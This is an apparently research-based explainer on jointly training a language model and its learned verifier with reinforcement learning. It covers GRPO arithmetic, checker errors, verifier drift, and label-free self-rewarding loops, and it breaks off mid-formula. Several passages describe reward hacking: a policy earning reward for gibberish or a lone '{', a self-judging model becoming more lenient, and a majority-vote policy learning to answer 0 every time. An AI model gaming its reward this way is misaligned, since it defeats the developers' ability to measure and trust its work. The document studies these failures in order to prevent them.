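# Mixing known-answer problems into the joint training of a language model and its verifier

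## How a language model and its verifier are trained together

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. The model, called the policy, answers a prompt, and a scoring procedure gives the answer a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more likely.

For a math problem with a known solution, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the policy's final answer with the stored one. No program can grade a condolence letter or career advice, so for open-ended tasks developers use a language model as the judge, called a learned verifier, reward model or critic. Some developers keep training the verifier during the same run as the policy, which is called co-training. The verifier then keeps up with changes in what the policy writes, but the standard of judgement also changes, and if the verifier's training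 labels come only from models, nothing ensures that the standard is accurate. Developers can help keep it accurate by mixing in known-answer problems, which are tasks where a program or a trusted label settles whether an answer is right.

### One step of training

Each training step takes a prompt, samples several answers from the policy, assigns each a reward and updates the parameters. Because sampling is random, the answers differ, and the useful information comes from comparing them. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the example of eight attempts at one math problem, which provide no success to reinforce if all are wrong and no failure to move away from if all are right.

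A common way to make the comparison is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an additional model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO doesn't need that model because it compares each response's reward with the group's average. DeepSeek still used GRPO for the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

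Suppose the policy writes four answers to one problem and their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The group mean is 0.5, and subtracting it from each reward gives the answers' advantages, which are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. The update makes the first and last answers more probable and the middle two less probable. GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every token (a word or word fragment) in it, so a correct step in a wrong answer also becomes less probable.

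GRPO in its original form also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how far they spread around their mean. For right-or-wrong rewards with k correct answers out of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, this is √(2 × 2)/4 = 0.5, so the advantages become +1, −1, −1 and +1. A harder problem might have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is then 0.25, the raw advantages are +0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one, and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantages become roughly +1.73 and −0.58. The division scales up the advantages by a factor of 2 in the first group and about 2.3 in the second, so it shifts weight toward problems that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

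An even split between correct and incorrect answers gives a prompt the strongest update, other things being equal, whether or not GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Bay and Yearick prove that the update's size is proportional to the standard deviation with the division and to its square without it. Relative to an even split, the group with one correct answer in four gets 87% of the weight with the division and 75% without it. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division to remove the extra relative weight it gives to uneven groups. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which draws practical lessons from this kind of training, concludes that the formula responds most strongly to prompts that are almost decided, but this is true only of single advantages, not of the prompt's whole update.

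When all rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 problems. A known-answer problem that is far too easy or far too hard for the policy therefore uses computation without helping the policy learn.

Many versions of the method also penalize the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually an earlier copy of itself. The distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers that the policy writes. Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and an answer that is twice as probable under the policy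 as under the reference model enters the average as log 2, or about 0.69. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Papers use different values of β. DeepSeekMath used 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy could move far from its starting point in stages. *Where and What to Reward* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) set β to zero. The penalty, which carries no information about correctness, can at most slow the policy's departure from the kind of answer that the verifier was built to judge.

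### Rule-based checkers and learned verifiers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a fixed program checks whether an answer is correct. The best-known case is the training of *DeepSeek-R1*. For math, the policy had to put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that the program could find it and compare it with the reference answer. For competition programming, the program ran the policy's code against test cases. A rule-based checker needs a reference answer or test suite for every problem and a policy answer it can parse, so it works only for math, code, logic and the parts of other tasks that a rule can test, such as the length of a text.

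Such a checker can reward a wrong answer, which is a false positive, or reject a right one, which is a false negative. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that what counts as an error depends on the designer's aim: if the reward is supposed to reflect valid reasoning, rewarding a correct final answer reached through flawed steps is also a false positive.

Math checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers. For example, a checker may reject "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours". The checkers wrongly rejected a larger share of correct answers when the model writing them was more capable, which is a problem for a method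 meant to produce more capable models.

Code checkers can also accept wrong programs, because a test suite may miss a bug. According to an audit cited in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), between 25% and 28.5% of the tasks examined in two public code benchmarks accept at least one wrong solution. Random mistakes tend to average out, but these errors don't, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time. The damage may still be modest. In the same study, a policy trained on a leaky suite, meaning one that accepts some wrong programs, still improved on its starting point, and the amount of reward going to wrong programs stayed flat during training.

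A learned verifier doesn't need a reference answer and works in any domain that its training covers, but it must be trained on examples of judgement. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek trained one reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that another of its models had ranked for helpfulness, and a second on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. Learned verifiers also suit tasks that are only partly checkable. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) have a model judge an answer against a checklist. One example is a request for a list of three bullets that must mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". An answer that meets only two of these three conditions earns a reward of 2/3.

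A learned verifier compares meaning, so it can accept correct answers that a rule rejects. Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck every answer the rule-based math checker rejected, and the trained policy's average score on math tests rose to 57.3, compared with 55.0 with the checker alone. However, a learned verifier's mistakes follow patterns, and reinforcement learning amplifies any pattern that earns reward. DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for reasoning tasks for this reason. It used them for general conversation, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because it had found that more steps could lead the policy to exploit them.

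### Why developers update the verifier

A fixed verifier is trained on answers from an earlier model. As training changes the policy, the verifier has to score answers that look less and less like its training examples. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that this mismatch is why optimizing too hard against a reward model makes answers worse. Retraining the reward model every few policy updates, with examples weighted to resemble the current policy's answers, clearly improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks.

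A fixed verifier can fail badly. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on math problems with a learned verifier that was kept frozen. The training reward climbed to nearly 1.0, its maximum, while average accuracy on five math tests fell from about 55% before training. The paper gives the final average as 39%, but the five scores it prints average 29%. A KL penalty with β at 0.001 did not prevent the collapse. When *Cooper* updated the verifier throughout the run, accuracy ended at 58.0%, slightly above the 57.5% that a rule-based checker achieved alone.

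*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed judge also eventually limits the policy's performance, because the judge cannot recognize improvements beyond its own competence. However, DeepSeek's other reason for avoiding learned rewards in reasoning tasks was that retraining them takes substantial computation and complicates the pipeline.

Updating the verifier requires a source of new labels. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between improving the policy with the reward model's scores and improving the reward model with comparisons of the policy's outputs, with no further human annotation. This solves the problem of stale examples, but each model's training signal then comes from the other model.

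The policy and the verifier can be two models with separate weights (the parameters that training adjusts), as in Cooper, so that updating one leaves the other unchanged. They can also share weights, so that a single model writes answers under one prompt and judges them under another. DeepSeek-V4 uses its policy as the reward model for tasks that are hard to verify, and reinforcement learning trains its judging alongside its writing. Sharing weights saves the memory and computation of a second model, and it is possible even when no stronger judge exists. But as Dash and colleagues explain, it also lets the model raise its reward by becoming a more lenient judge, whereas a policy with a fixed outside verifier can gain only by writing answers that the verifier already scores highly.

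### Drift, saturation and reward hacking

Drift is a growing gap between the learned verifier's judgements and the truth as training goes on. For example, a verifier might accept 10 out of every 100 wrong answers at the start of a run and 40 out of 100 a thousand steps later. The gap can grow because the verifier's parameters have changed or because the answers it judges have changed. The verifier can also err towards strictness, rejecting a growing share of correct answers. Dash and colleagues describe the lenient extreme, in which a model that judges its own answers approves almost all of them.

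Saturation is the point where further rounds of self-judged training no longer improve the model. Lu and colleagues note that in earlier self-judging schemes, the quality of judgement could lag behind the quality of the answers, and the gains levelled off. This can happen in GRPO when the verifier stops distinguishing between answers, even if its scores are not badly wrong. For example, if a policy writes four essays of different quality and its verifier gives each of them 8 out of 10, every advantage is zero and the update changes nothing.

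Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the task better. In one run by Huang and colleagues, the policy's reward surged after about 450 rounds of training, but its success rate, as judged by a stronger model, later dropped steeply. Many of the rewarded answers were a single character such as "{" or long gibberish. The verifier in that run was fixed, so reward hacking can happen without co-training. The verifier had also scored better than its untuned predecessor on a test set of ordinary answers, which suggests that accuracy on such a set poorly predicts how reliable a verifier will be once a policy is optimizing against it.

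### Three places where a known answer can enter

A known answer can serve as a training label for the verifier. The policy attempts a problem, a checker marks the attempt against the known answer, and the verifier learns to agree with the mark. Hong and colleagues start with an attempt that the rule-based checker accepts and have an assistant model rewrite it to end in a wrong answer. After the checker confirms that the new answer is wrong, they train the verifier to score the original above the rewrite. At much larger scale, *Kimi K2* (2025) describes continuously updating its critic on answers to checkable prompts. Training on these labels changes the verifier's parameters, so it can in principle also change how the verifier judges open-ended tasks.

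A checker can also score the policy's attempt against the known answer. That score serves as the reward, as in RLVR, and the learned verifier is not used. Training on this reward leaves the verifier unchanged if the two models have separate weights. If they share weights, the same update also changes the verifier, even though the reward doesn't measure how well it judges answers.

Finally, the verifier can see the known answer while it judges an attempt. The verifier in Cooper receives the reference answer along with the question and the attempt, and it classified 89.4% of attempts correctly on a math benchmark where about half the attempts were right. Five general reward models without the reference scored between 47% and 53%, about what guessing would give. The comparison somewhat favors Cooper's verifier, which Hong and colleagues had trained for exactly this task on 58,700 examples. Showing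 the verifier the answer makes a single judgement easier but does not itself train either model, and it is not possible for open-ended tasks, which have no reference answer.

One system may combine these uses of known answers. Cooper uses them as labels and as information, while the policy's reward is the learned verifier's score. URPO's shared-weight model gets its reward on math and code from the known answer. It learns to judge from trusted rankings, which serve as labels. Its reward for judging depends on how closely its own ranking of several answers matches the trusted one. On open-ended prompts in the same batch, the model scores its own answers without a known answer.

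## How verifiers drift or stop improving when only models supply the labels

Researchers have built training loops that use no known answers, mainly because labels are scarce and expensive. In some, a language model grades its own answers. In others, a program computes a reward from votes among the model's answers or from the model's confidence. Most of these loops improve the model at first, but then the gains may level off, the verifier may become more lenient, or accuracy may collapse while the reward keeps rising. A few designs have stayed stable for a few hundred training steps.

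### Models that grade their own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, both write answers and grade them. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings, and added no human labels after that round. In each of the next two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times on a five-point scale. They then paired the best and worst answers to each prompt and trained the model on several thousand such pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more probable relative to the rejected one. The updated model graded the answers in the following round.

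The model's answers improved, as judged by GPT-4. Their win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's answers on 805 prompts rose from 9.9% after the first round to 15.4% after the second and 20.4% after the third. The model also became slightly better at judging. Its ranking of two answers matched the human ranking 78.7% of the time after the first round and 81.7% after the third. Most of the improvement in judging came from the human grading examples, however, which raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, while the self-judged rounds added 3 points.

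However, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with known answers, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the same rounds. Yuan and colleagues point out that their prompts contained few reasoning tasks, so the loop had little opportunity to improve reasoning. The average answer also more than doubled in length. Language-model judges tend to favor long answers, which may account for part of the higher win rate, although a small blind comparison by the researchers agreed with GPT-4. They expected the improvement to level off in practice, but they stopped after three rounds and had seen no plateau by then.

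*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) found the plateau. It trained a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for four rounds of 5,000 prompts each, choosing training pairs to discourage long answers. It tested the self-rewarding loop alone and with added training of the model's judging. The win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for answer length, were as follows:

| Round | Self-rewarding only | With added judge training |
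|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The plain loop gained 4.5 points in the third round and only 0.6 in the fourth. According to the paper, the gains shrank because the loop trains the model to write better answers but not to judge them better. To train the judge, the researchers gave the same model a third role, the meta-judge. The model wrote 11 judgements of each answer, and the meta-judge compared them two at a time. The best and worst judgements then became a training pair, just as the best and worst answers did.

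The evidence for this explanation is mixed. On pairs of answers that GPT-4 had ranked, the model with judge training agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time after four rounds, compared with 53.0% for the plain loop and 56.0% for the original model. But in a second test, where each model chose its own best and worst answers, the two versions ended almost level at 64.5% and 64.4%. Agreement with human rankings rose at first and then partly fell back. On a benchmark of harder prompts, the final scores were 29.1% with judge training and 27.3% without it, each with a margin of error of about two points.

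Training the judge also caused drift. When two judgements gave an answer different scores, the meta-judge chose the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The model therefore learned to give higher scores, and its average for answers written by the original model rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5. Because the same unchanged model wrote these answers, the increase reflects a more lenient judge, not better writing. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and they report that the rising scores made it harder to tell good answers from better ones.

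### Rising approval with flat accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, checked a self-judging training loop against known answers that the loop never used. Qwen3-4B, Alibaba's small open model, answered GSM8K problems, judged its answers without seeing the solutions, and trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds of 128 training problems each, the share of answers the judge accepted on the 1,319 test problems had risen from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct went from 21% to 20%. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted (its false-positive rate) rose from 65% to 91%.

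The low accuracy was deliberate. Zhou had the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, because a model that is often wrong gives a faulty judge more to get wrong. If a is the share of correct answers, the gap between approval and accuracy is

(1 − a) × false-positive rate − a × false-negative rate,

where the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The gap can't exceed 1 − a. With 20% accuracy it can reach 80 percentage points, and Zhou observed 74. When the model reasoned normally and got between 76% and 88% of problems right, the gap was only 9 to 13 points. The main experiment therefore shows something close to the worst case, which is most relevant to tasks at the edge of a model's ability.

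A frozen copy of the original judge also became less reliable. On a subset of 128 problems, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers the model gave before training and 89% of those it gave after one round. This drift came only from changes in the answers, whereas the drift in the meta-rewarding experiment came from changes in the judge.

Zhou also replaced the judge's verdict with an exact comparison to the known answer and kept the algorithm and data the same. Accuracy then rose by 3 points and the gap hardly changed, which points to the self-judged reward as the cause. Using judges from other model families didn't solve the problem. A Llama judge accepted 57% of the trained model's wrong answers, up from 48%, and a judge from Google's Gemma family accepted 92%, up from 76%. Requiring approval from judges from three families still let through 55% of the wrong answers. When a Gemma model served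 as both policy and judge, however, approval rose without accuracy in only three of five runs and stayed level in the other two.

### Rewards from majority votes and from confidence

Math problems have short final answers, so a program can create a label without a judge by sampling many answers and treating the most common one as correct. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) is a widely used version of this method. Other methods reward the model's confidence directly. They may reward low entropy, meaning the model puts most of its probability on a few possible next words, or a related measure called self-certainty.

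Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tested majority voting, low entropy and self-certainty as rewards on Qwen and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained on MATH (7,500 competition problems) and DAPO-14k (about 14,100 problems), and the longer runs lasted roughly 300 steps of 128 problems each. Training collapsed on both datasets under all three rewards. Under majority voting and low entropy, the reward quickly climbed higher than under any other method, while the accuracy of the majority-vote labels improved briefly and then fell to near zero, so almost every answer treated as correct was wrong.

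In one example, the majority-vote model correctly worked out that the answer to a fraction problem was 142, then gave 0 as its final answer. It had learned to answer 0 to every question, because identical answers always match the majority vote. The model trained for low entropy instead repeated the same words until it reached its length limit, since repetitive text is easy to predict.

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, found a slower decline when they ran TTRL on MATH with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model for a little over 200 steps. The majority answer was correct on about 70% of problems, with no improvement during training. Yet reward accuracy, the share of answers that received the correct reward, fell from about 95% to 80%. The decline may have been slower partly because they sampled 64 answers per problem for the vote, while Zhang and colleagues sampled 8.

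Reward accuracy can fall even when the labels get no worse, because the harm from a wrong label depends on how many answers match it. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, and the policy makes eight attempts. Two give 15, and the other six give six different wrong answers. The majority vote makes 15 the label, so the two 15s are wrongly rewarded, but the other six answers correctly earn nothing, and six of the eight rewards are right. Training then makes 15 more common. Once seven attempts give 15 and the eighth gives another wrong answer, only one reward is right, although the label is still 15. Pan and colleagues call this the consensus trap. Discarding problems with weak majorities didn't improve reward accuracy in their tests, since the most damaging errors had strong majorities.

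### How the loop confirms its own errors

In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe the process as a cycle and propose three ways to measure its bias. Two problems with eight attempts each illustrate it. On problem A, six attempts give the correct answer. On problem B, five attempts agree on a wrong answer, one is correct, and two give other wrong answers.

A majority vote rewards the six correct attempts on A, and all eight rewards there are right. On B it gives a reward of 1 to the five wrong attempts that agree and 0 to the other three, including the correct one. The average reward on B is 0.625, so under GRPO the common wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.375 and the correct answer gets −0.625, before any division by the standard deviation. The update makes the wrong answer more probable and the correct one less probable, so the wrong answer is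 likely to win the next vote by a wider margin. If all eight attempts eventually agree on it, every advantage is zero and further training on B doesn't correct the mistake.

The noise rate is the average size of the reward errors, |rᵢ − rᵢ*|, where rᵢ is the reward that attempt i received and rᵢ* is the reward it should have received. Six of the sixteen rewards in the example are wrong, all of them on B, so the noise rate is 6/16, or 0.375.

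The self-feedback rate measures how closely the reward follows the policy's own answers. It is 1 minus the average of |rᵢ − r̃ᵢ|, where rᵢ is the actual reward and r̃ᵢ is the reward that those answers alone would produce. When the reward comes from a plain majority vote over the policy's answers, the two are identical, so the rate is 1, its maximum. The rate could be lower if the reward came partly from another model.

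The symmetry measure shows whether the errors lean toward rewarding wrong answers or toward withholding reward from correct ones. It is the ratio of missing reward to undeserved reward, minus the value that ratio would have if errors affected correct and wrong attempts at the same rate. In the example, one correct attempt missed a reward and five wrong attempts received one, so the ratio is 1/5, or 0.2. With equal error rates, it would equal the number of correct attempts divided by the number of wrong ones, which is 7/9, or about 0.78. The measure is therefore about −0.58, and a negative value means that the errors lean toward undeserved reward.

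To separate the effects of the three biases, Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on synthetic arithmetic, starting with exact rewards and corrupting them in controlled ways. More noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and beyond a certain level training collapsed. At the same level of noise, undeserved reward did more damage than missing reward, because it pushes the policy toward wrong answers, while missing reward only weakens the push toward correct ones. This favors rule-based math checkers, which mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Linking the reward more closely to the answers the policy already favored amplified the existing trend, helping on problems where the majority was right and hurting where it was wrong.

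When the same researchers ran actual label-free loops, noise grew during training and increasingly consisted of undeserved reward. They also compared rewards at a larger scale, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model on about 17,000 problems. All runs used GRPO with a KL penalty of β = 0.001. The table gives results on six math benchmarks with eight attempts per problem.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | Problems solved in at least one of eight attempts |
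|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Exact check against known answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| The model's own judgement | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Share of attempts that agree | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Votes pooled from two policies | 37.5% | 52.8% |

Self-judging cut accuracy roughly in half. Majority voting improved accuracy a little over half as much as exact checking did. In the right-hand column, however, the model trained with majority voting solved fewer problems in eight attempts than the untrained model. The same was true of every label-free method that Tan and colleagues tested. These methods made common answers more common, which raises average accuracy when the common answer is right, but they also removed some correct answers that the model had found only occasionally.

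### What theory says about self-rewarding

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeated self-rewarding can succeed even from a poor start. In its analysis, the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to it. The theory therefore describes training that rewards confidence more closely than training in which a model writes out judgements.

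The proof depends on the policy condition number, which is the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the probability of the model's most likely response. If p is 0.25 for every prompt, the condition number is 4, and if p is 0.8, it is 1.25. When the number is high, the model spreads its probability over many responses, and a single round of self-rewarding may fail unless it uses many samples. Over several rounds, however, the influence of the starting model shrinks exponentially, and the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples per round.

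The guarantee assumes that the class of models being trained can represent the ideal result of an update. It also assumes that, throughout training, the most likely response to every prompt stays above a fixed minimum probability and ahead of the second most likely response by a fixed margin. None of these conditions concerns whether the response is correct. In the proof, the "optimal" response is the one the model assigns the highest probability, and failure means giving that response a probability of one half or less.

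The exact solution to the update raises every probability to a power greater than one and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the power is 2 and the model starts with a wrong response at 50%, the correct response at 40% and another wrong response at 10%. After one round the probabilities are about 60%, 38% and 2%. After three rounds they are about 86%, 14% and almost zero. The process has converged, as the theorem guarantees, but on a wrong response. If the correct response had started at 50% and the first wrong one at 40%, the model would have become confident in the correct response instead. This helps explain why label-free training often works at first, since a capable model's most probable answer is correct on many problems.

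Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, ask whether exploration can keep such a loop from settling on one answer. They define exploration as any term in the training objective that keeps probability spread over several answers. They analyze a single problem under a reward for agreement and find three regimes, set by the strength of the exploration term. The policy always ends up concentrated on one answer if the strength is below a lower boundary, and always stays spread out if it is above an upper boundary. Between the two boundaries, the result depends on the policy's starting point.

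In the simplest case, exploration pulls the policy toward equal probabilities for all answers. With n possible answers, the lower boundary is 1/n and the upper boundary is n/(4(n − 1)). For ten answers, these are 0.1 and about 0.28. If one answer leads with probability M below one half and the others are equally likely, exploration must be stronger than nM(1 − M)/(n − 1) to prevent collapse. For ten answers, this threshold is about 0.18 when the leading answer has 20% of the probability and 0.27 when it has 40%. Preventing collapse therefore takes less exploration early in training than later.

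This kind of exploration cannot turn a wrong majority into a right one. Hwang and Hwang prove that a term treating all answers alike never changes their order, so the answer that leads at the start still leads at the end. They tested a bonus for rare answers on 500 competition problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen math model. The bonus prevented collapse and raised the share of problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts, but it lowered accuracy on a single attempt. Concentrating on the majority answer improves single-attempt accuracy whenever the majority is right. Exploration helps by keeping correct answers among the samples, where an outside check could still find and reward them.

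### Why some label-free loops stay stable

The stable loops rely on a label source that does not make more mistakes simply because the policy has become more confident in a wrong answer. The unstable loops lack such a source. In a plain majority vote, the policy's answers determine the label, so a wrong answer is more likely to become the label as the policy grows more confident in it. The loops that avoided collapse all made the labels less dependent on the policy's confidence.

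Zhang and colleagues took the labels from a slow-moving teacher, whose parameters are a weighted average of its own earlier parameters and those of the current policy. The policy's share in each update is 1% at the start of training and falls to 0.01% by the end. A vote among the teacher's answers, rather than the policy's, determines each label. Training stayed stable on both MATH and DAPO-14k, and the labels became more accurate as it went on. With a fixed teacher, label accuracy stayed roughly constant and the final policy was weaker. The source of the labels should therefore improve along with the policy, but slowly enough to avoid picking up the policy's latest mistakes.

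The same researchers also tried having a larger model reword each problem, then using the majority answer to one version as the label for the other. Training was stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k. The current policy still answered both versions, so an error it made under both wordings could reinforce itself as before.

Training with the slow teacher was stable, but it worked less well than exact checking on hard problems. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DAPO-14k without known answers solved 16.4% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 24.6% for the same model trained with known answers. On the much easier GSM8K, the label-free model did better, solving 94.0% compared with 87.2%.

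CoVerRL keeps the majority vote but also trains the same model, in the same run, to act as a verifier. The verifier reads the reasoning behind the majority answer, and the loop drops the problem if most of the verifier's verdicts are negative. The verifier also trains without known-correct labels. It learns to accept the majority answer and reject the least common one, on the assumption that the majority is right more often.

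This worked on three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. For the smallest, the accuracy of the majority labels rose from 75% to nearly 88%, and reward accuracy stayed above 90%. The model's ability to check its own solutions to competition problems improved from 55.8% to 81.2%. Late in training, the filter still missed about half of the wrong solutions, though it threw out only about 5% of the correct ones. Its success also depended on the starting model, because a verifier that learns from votes needs votes that are mostly right.

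The balance of the verifier's training examples mattered too. Pan and colleagues built a comparison system that also trained a verifier on majority votes but did not use equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Its verifier came to reject nearly all answers, correct or not, and the policy's accuracy fell from about 45% to nearly zero. Dash and colleagues describe the opposite collapse, in which the verifier approves everything. CoVerRL uses equal numbers and a different training algorithm, so balance may not be the only reason it avoided this outcome. In another test, the verifier gave its verdict without reasoning first. Its responses shrank from more than 500 tokens to almost none within 100 steps, and it became much less accurate.

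Using two policies instead of one also weakens the link between confidence and reward. Tan and colleagues trained two policies on different portions of the data, pooled their votes and gave partial credit to minority answers when the vote was uncertain. This produced the 37.5% average accuracy in the table above, close to the 38.9% from exact checking. The two policies must make different mistakes for this to work, because a pooled vote still rewards an error that both make.

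Zhou found that a judge's verdict depends less on the answer it is judging if the judge must first write down its own. On the 128-problem subset, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when the prompt told it to recompute the solution. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. A stricter version, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer, also worked as a training reward. Across three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the loop was stable but did not make the policy better at math.

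A judge that solves a problem before grading it can't be more reliable than its own problem solving. If its answer is independent of the policy's, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its error rate on those problems. The Qwen judge solved about 93% of the GSM8K problems, which put the limit at about 7%. In a test on programming problems, answering first helped the larger judges but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. The method also needs a final answer that a program can compare exactly, so it doesn't extend to open-ended tasks.

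## Training the verifier on answers whose correctness is known

The label-free loops that stayed stable did so by making the labels depend less on the policy's confidence. A rule-based checker's labels don't depend on that confidence at all, because the stored answer to a math problem stays the same however often the policy gets the problem wrong. Developers can therefore train the learned verifier on the checker's labels for the policy's math and code answers.

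### Turning marked answers into training examples

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to one problem, and the checker accepts five and rejects three. This gives eight single-answer examples, each containing the problem, an answer and its mark. It also gives 5 × 3 = 15 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. In general, k right answers out of G give G single-answer examples and k(G − k) pairs. A group of eight gives 16 pairs if four answers are right, 7 if one is right, and none if all are right or all are wrong.

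The same product, k(G − k), appears in the standard deviation of GRPO's rewards. The problems from which the policy learns most therefore also supply the most pairs. A problem from which it learns nothing supplies no pairs, although it still gives eight single-answer labels. The 15 pairs are not independent, because they all come from eight labels. Each wrong answer appears in five pairs and each right answer in three.

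A common type of verifier takes a single answer and outputs the probability p that it is right. Training minimizes a loss of −log p when the answer is right and −log(1 − p) when it is wrong. If p is 0.8, the loss is 0.22 for a right answer and 1.61 for a wrong one, so the loss is largest when the verifier is confident and wrong.

For pairs, the verifier gives each answer a score s, and the loss is

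−log σ(s_right − s_wrong), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The loss is 0.31 if the right answer scores one point higher than the wrong one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

The loss on a pair depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding five points to every score leaves it unchanged, so training on pairs can't stop a verifier from becoming more lenient overall. This may be harmless in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. But it matters if the verifier must accept or reject answers at a fixed threshold, or if its scale has a maximum, as in the meta-rewarding experiment, where scores bunched near 5 out of 5.

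Single-answer labels have a different weakness. If the policy solves 95% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones, the verifier can lower its loss just by recognizing easy problems and accepting whatever the policy writes. It would then give all answers to a problem the same score, and the policy would learn nothing from those scores. Pairs prevent this because both answers are to the same problem.

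A verifier that writes its judgement in words can learn from the same examples. Developers prompt it to judge whether an answer is right, or which of two answers is better, and reward verdicts that match the checker's marks. Judging then becomes another known-answer problem, which GRPO can train in the usual way. For pairs, developers need to shuffle the order of the answers, or the verifier could learn that the right one always comes first.

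### How the checker's mistakes reach the verifier

Hong and colleagues tested Math-Verify, a rule-based math checker, on 1,098 answers. It accepted 360, of which 345 (96%) were correct, and rejected 738, of which 204 (28%) were also correct. If a verifier were trained on all these labels, many correct answers in its training data would be marked wrong, often because their format was unusual. The verifier could then learn to reject such answers too, which is the fault developers want a learned verifier to overcome.

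Such errors affect a larger share of the labels when answers are paired. Suppose one of the three rejected answers in the earlier example is actually right. Then one of the eight single-answer labels (12.5%) is wrong. But that answer appears in five of the 15 pairs, so a third of the pairs train the verifier to prefer one right answer over another.

One remedy is to keep only the labels that two different methods agree on. Before reinforcement learning began, Hong and colleagues collected about 65,000 answers from 11 language models and marked them with both Math-Verify and a small language model, Qwen3-4B. The two agreed on 58,700, which became the verifier's first training set. This filter removed correct answers that Math-Verify had rejected and Qwen3-4B had accepted, which are the cases where a learned verifier is most useful. The trained verifier still reached 89% accuracy on a math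 benchmark where Math-Verify reached 80%, so it had learned more than Math-Verify's rules.

The checker also accepts a correct final answer when the policy reached it through two errors that cancel out. A verifier that reads the whole solution then learns to approve both errors.

### Why the examples should be fresh and balanced

The labels on old answers remain correct, but the answers show mistakes the policy used to make. Early in training, a policy might make arithmetic errors. Later, it might learn to end a wrong solution by confidently claiming to have checked the result when it hasn't. If the verifier trained only on the early answers, its training data would not include this behavior. When the policy does this on a known-answer problem, the checker marks the answer wrong, which gives the verifier a correctly labeled example to train on.

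On-policy examples also require little extra computation. In ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the policy has already written the answers and the checker has already marked them to compute the reward, so only training the verifier adds computation.

Fresh answers can still be badly balanced. Consider a verifier that can't tell right from wrong and gives every answer the same probability p. If a share a of the answers is right, its average loss is

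−a log p − (1 − a) log(1 − p),

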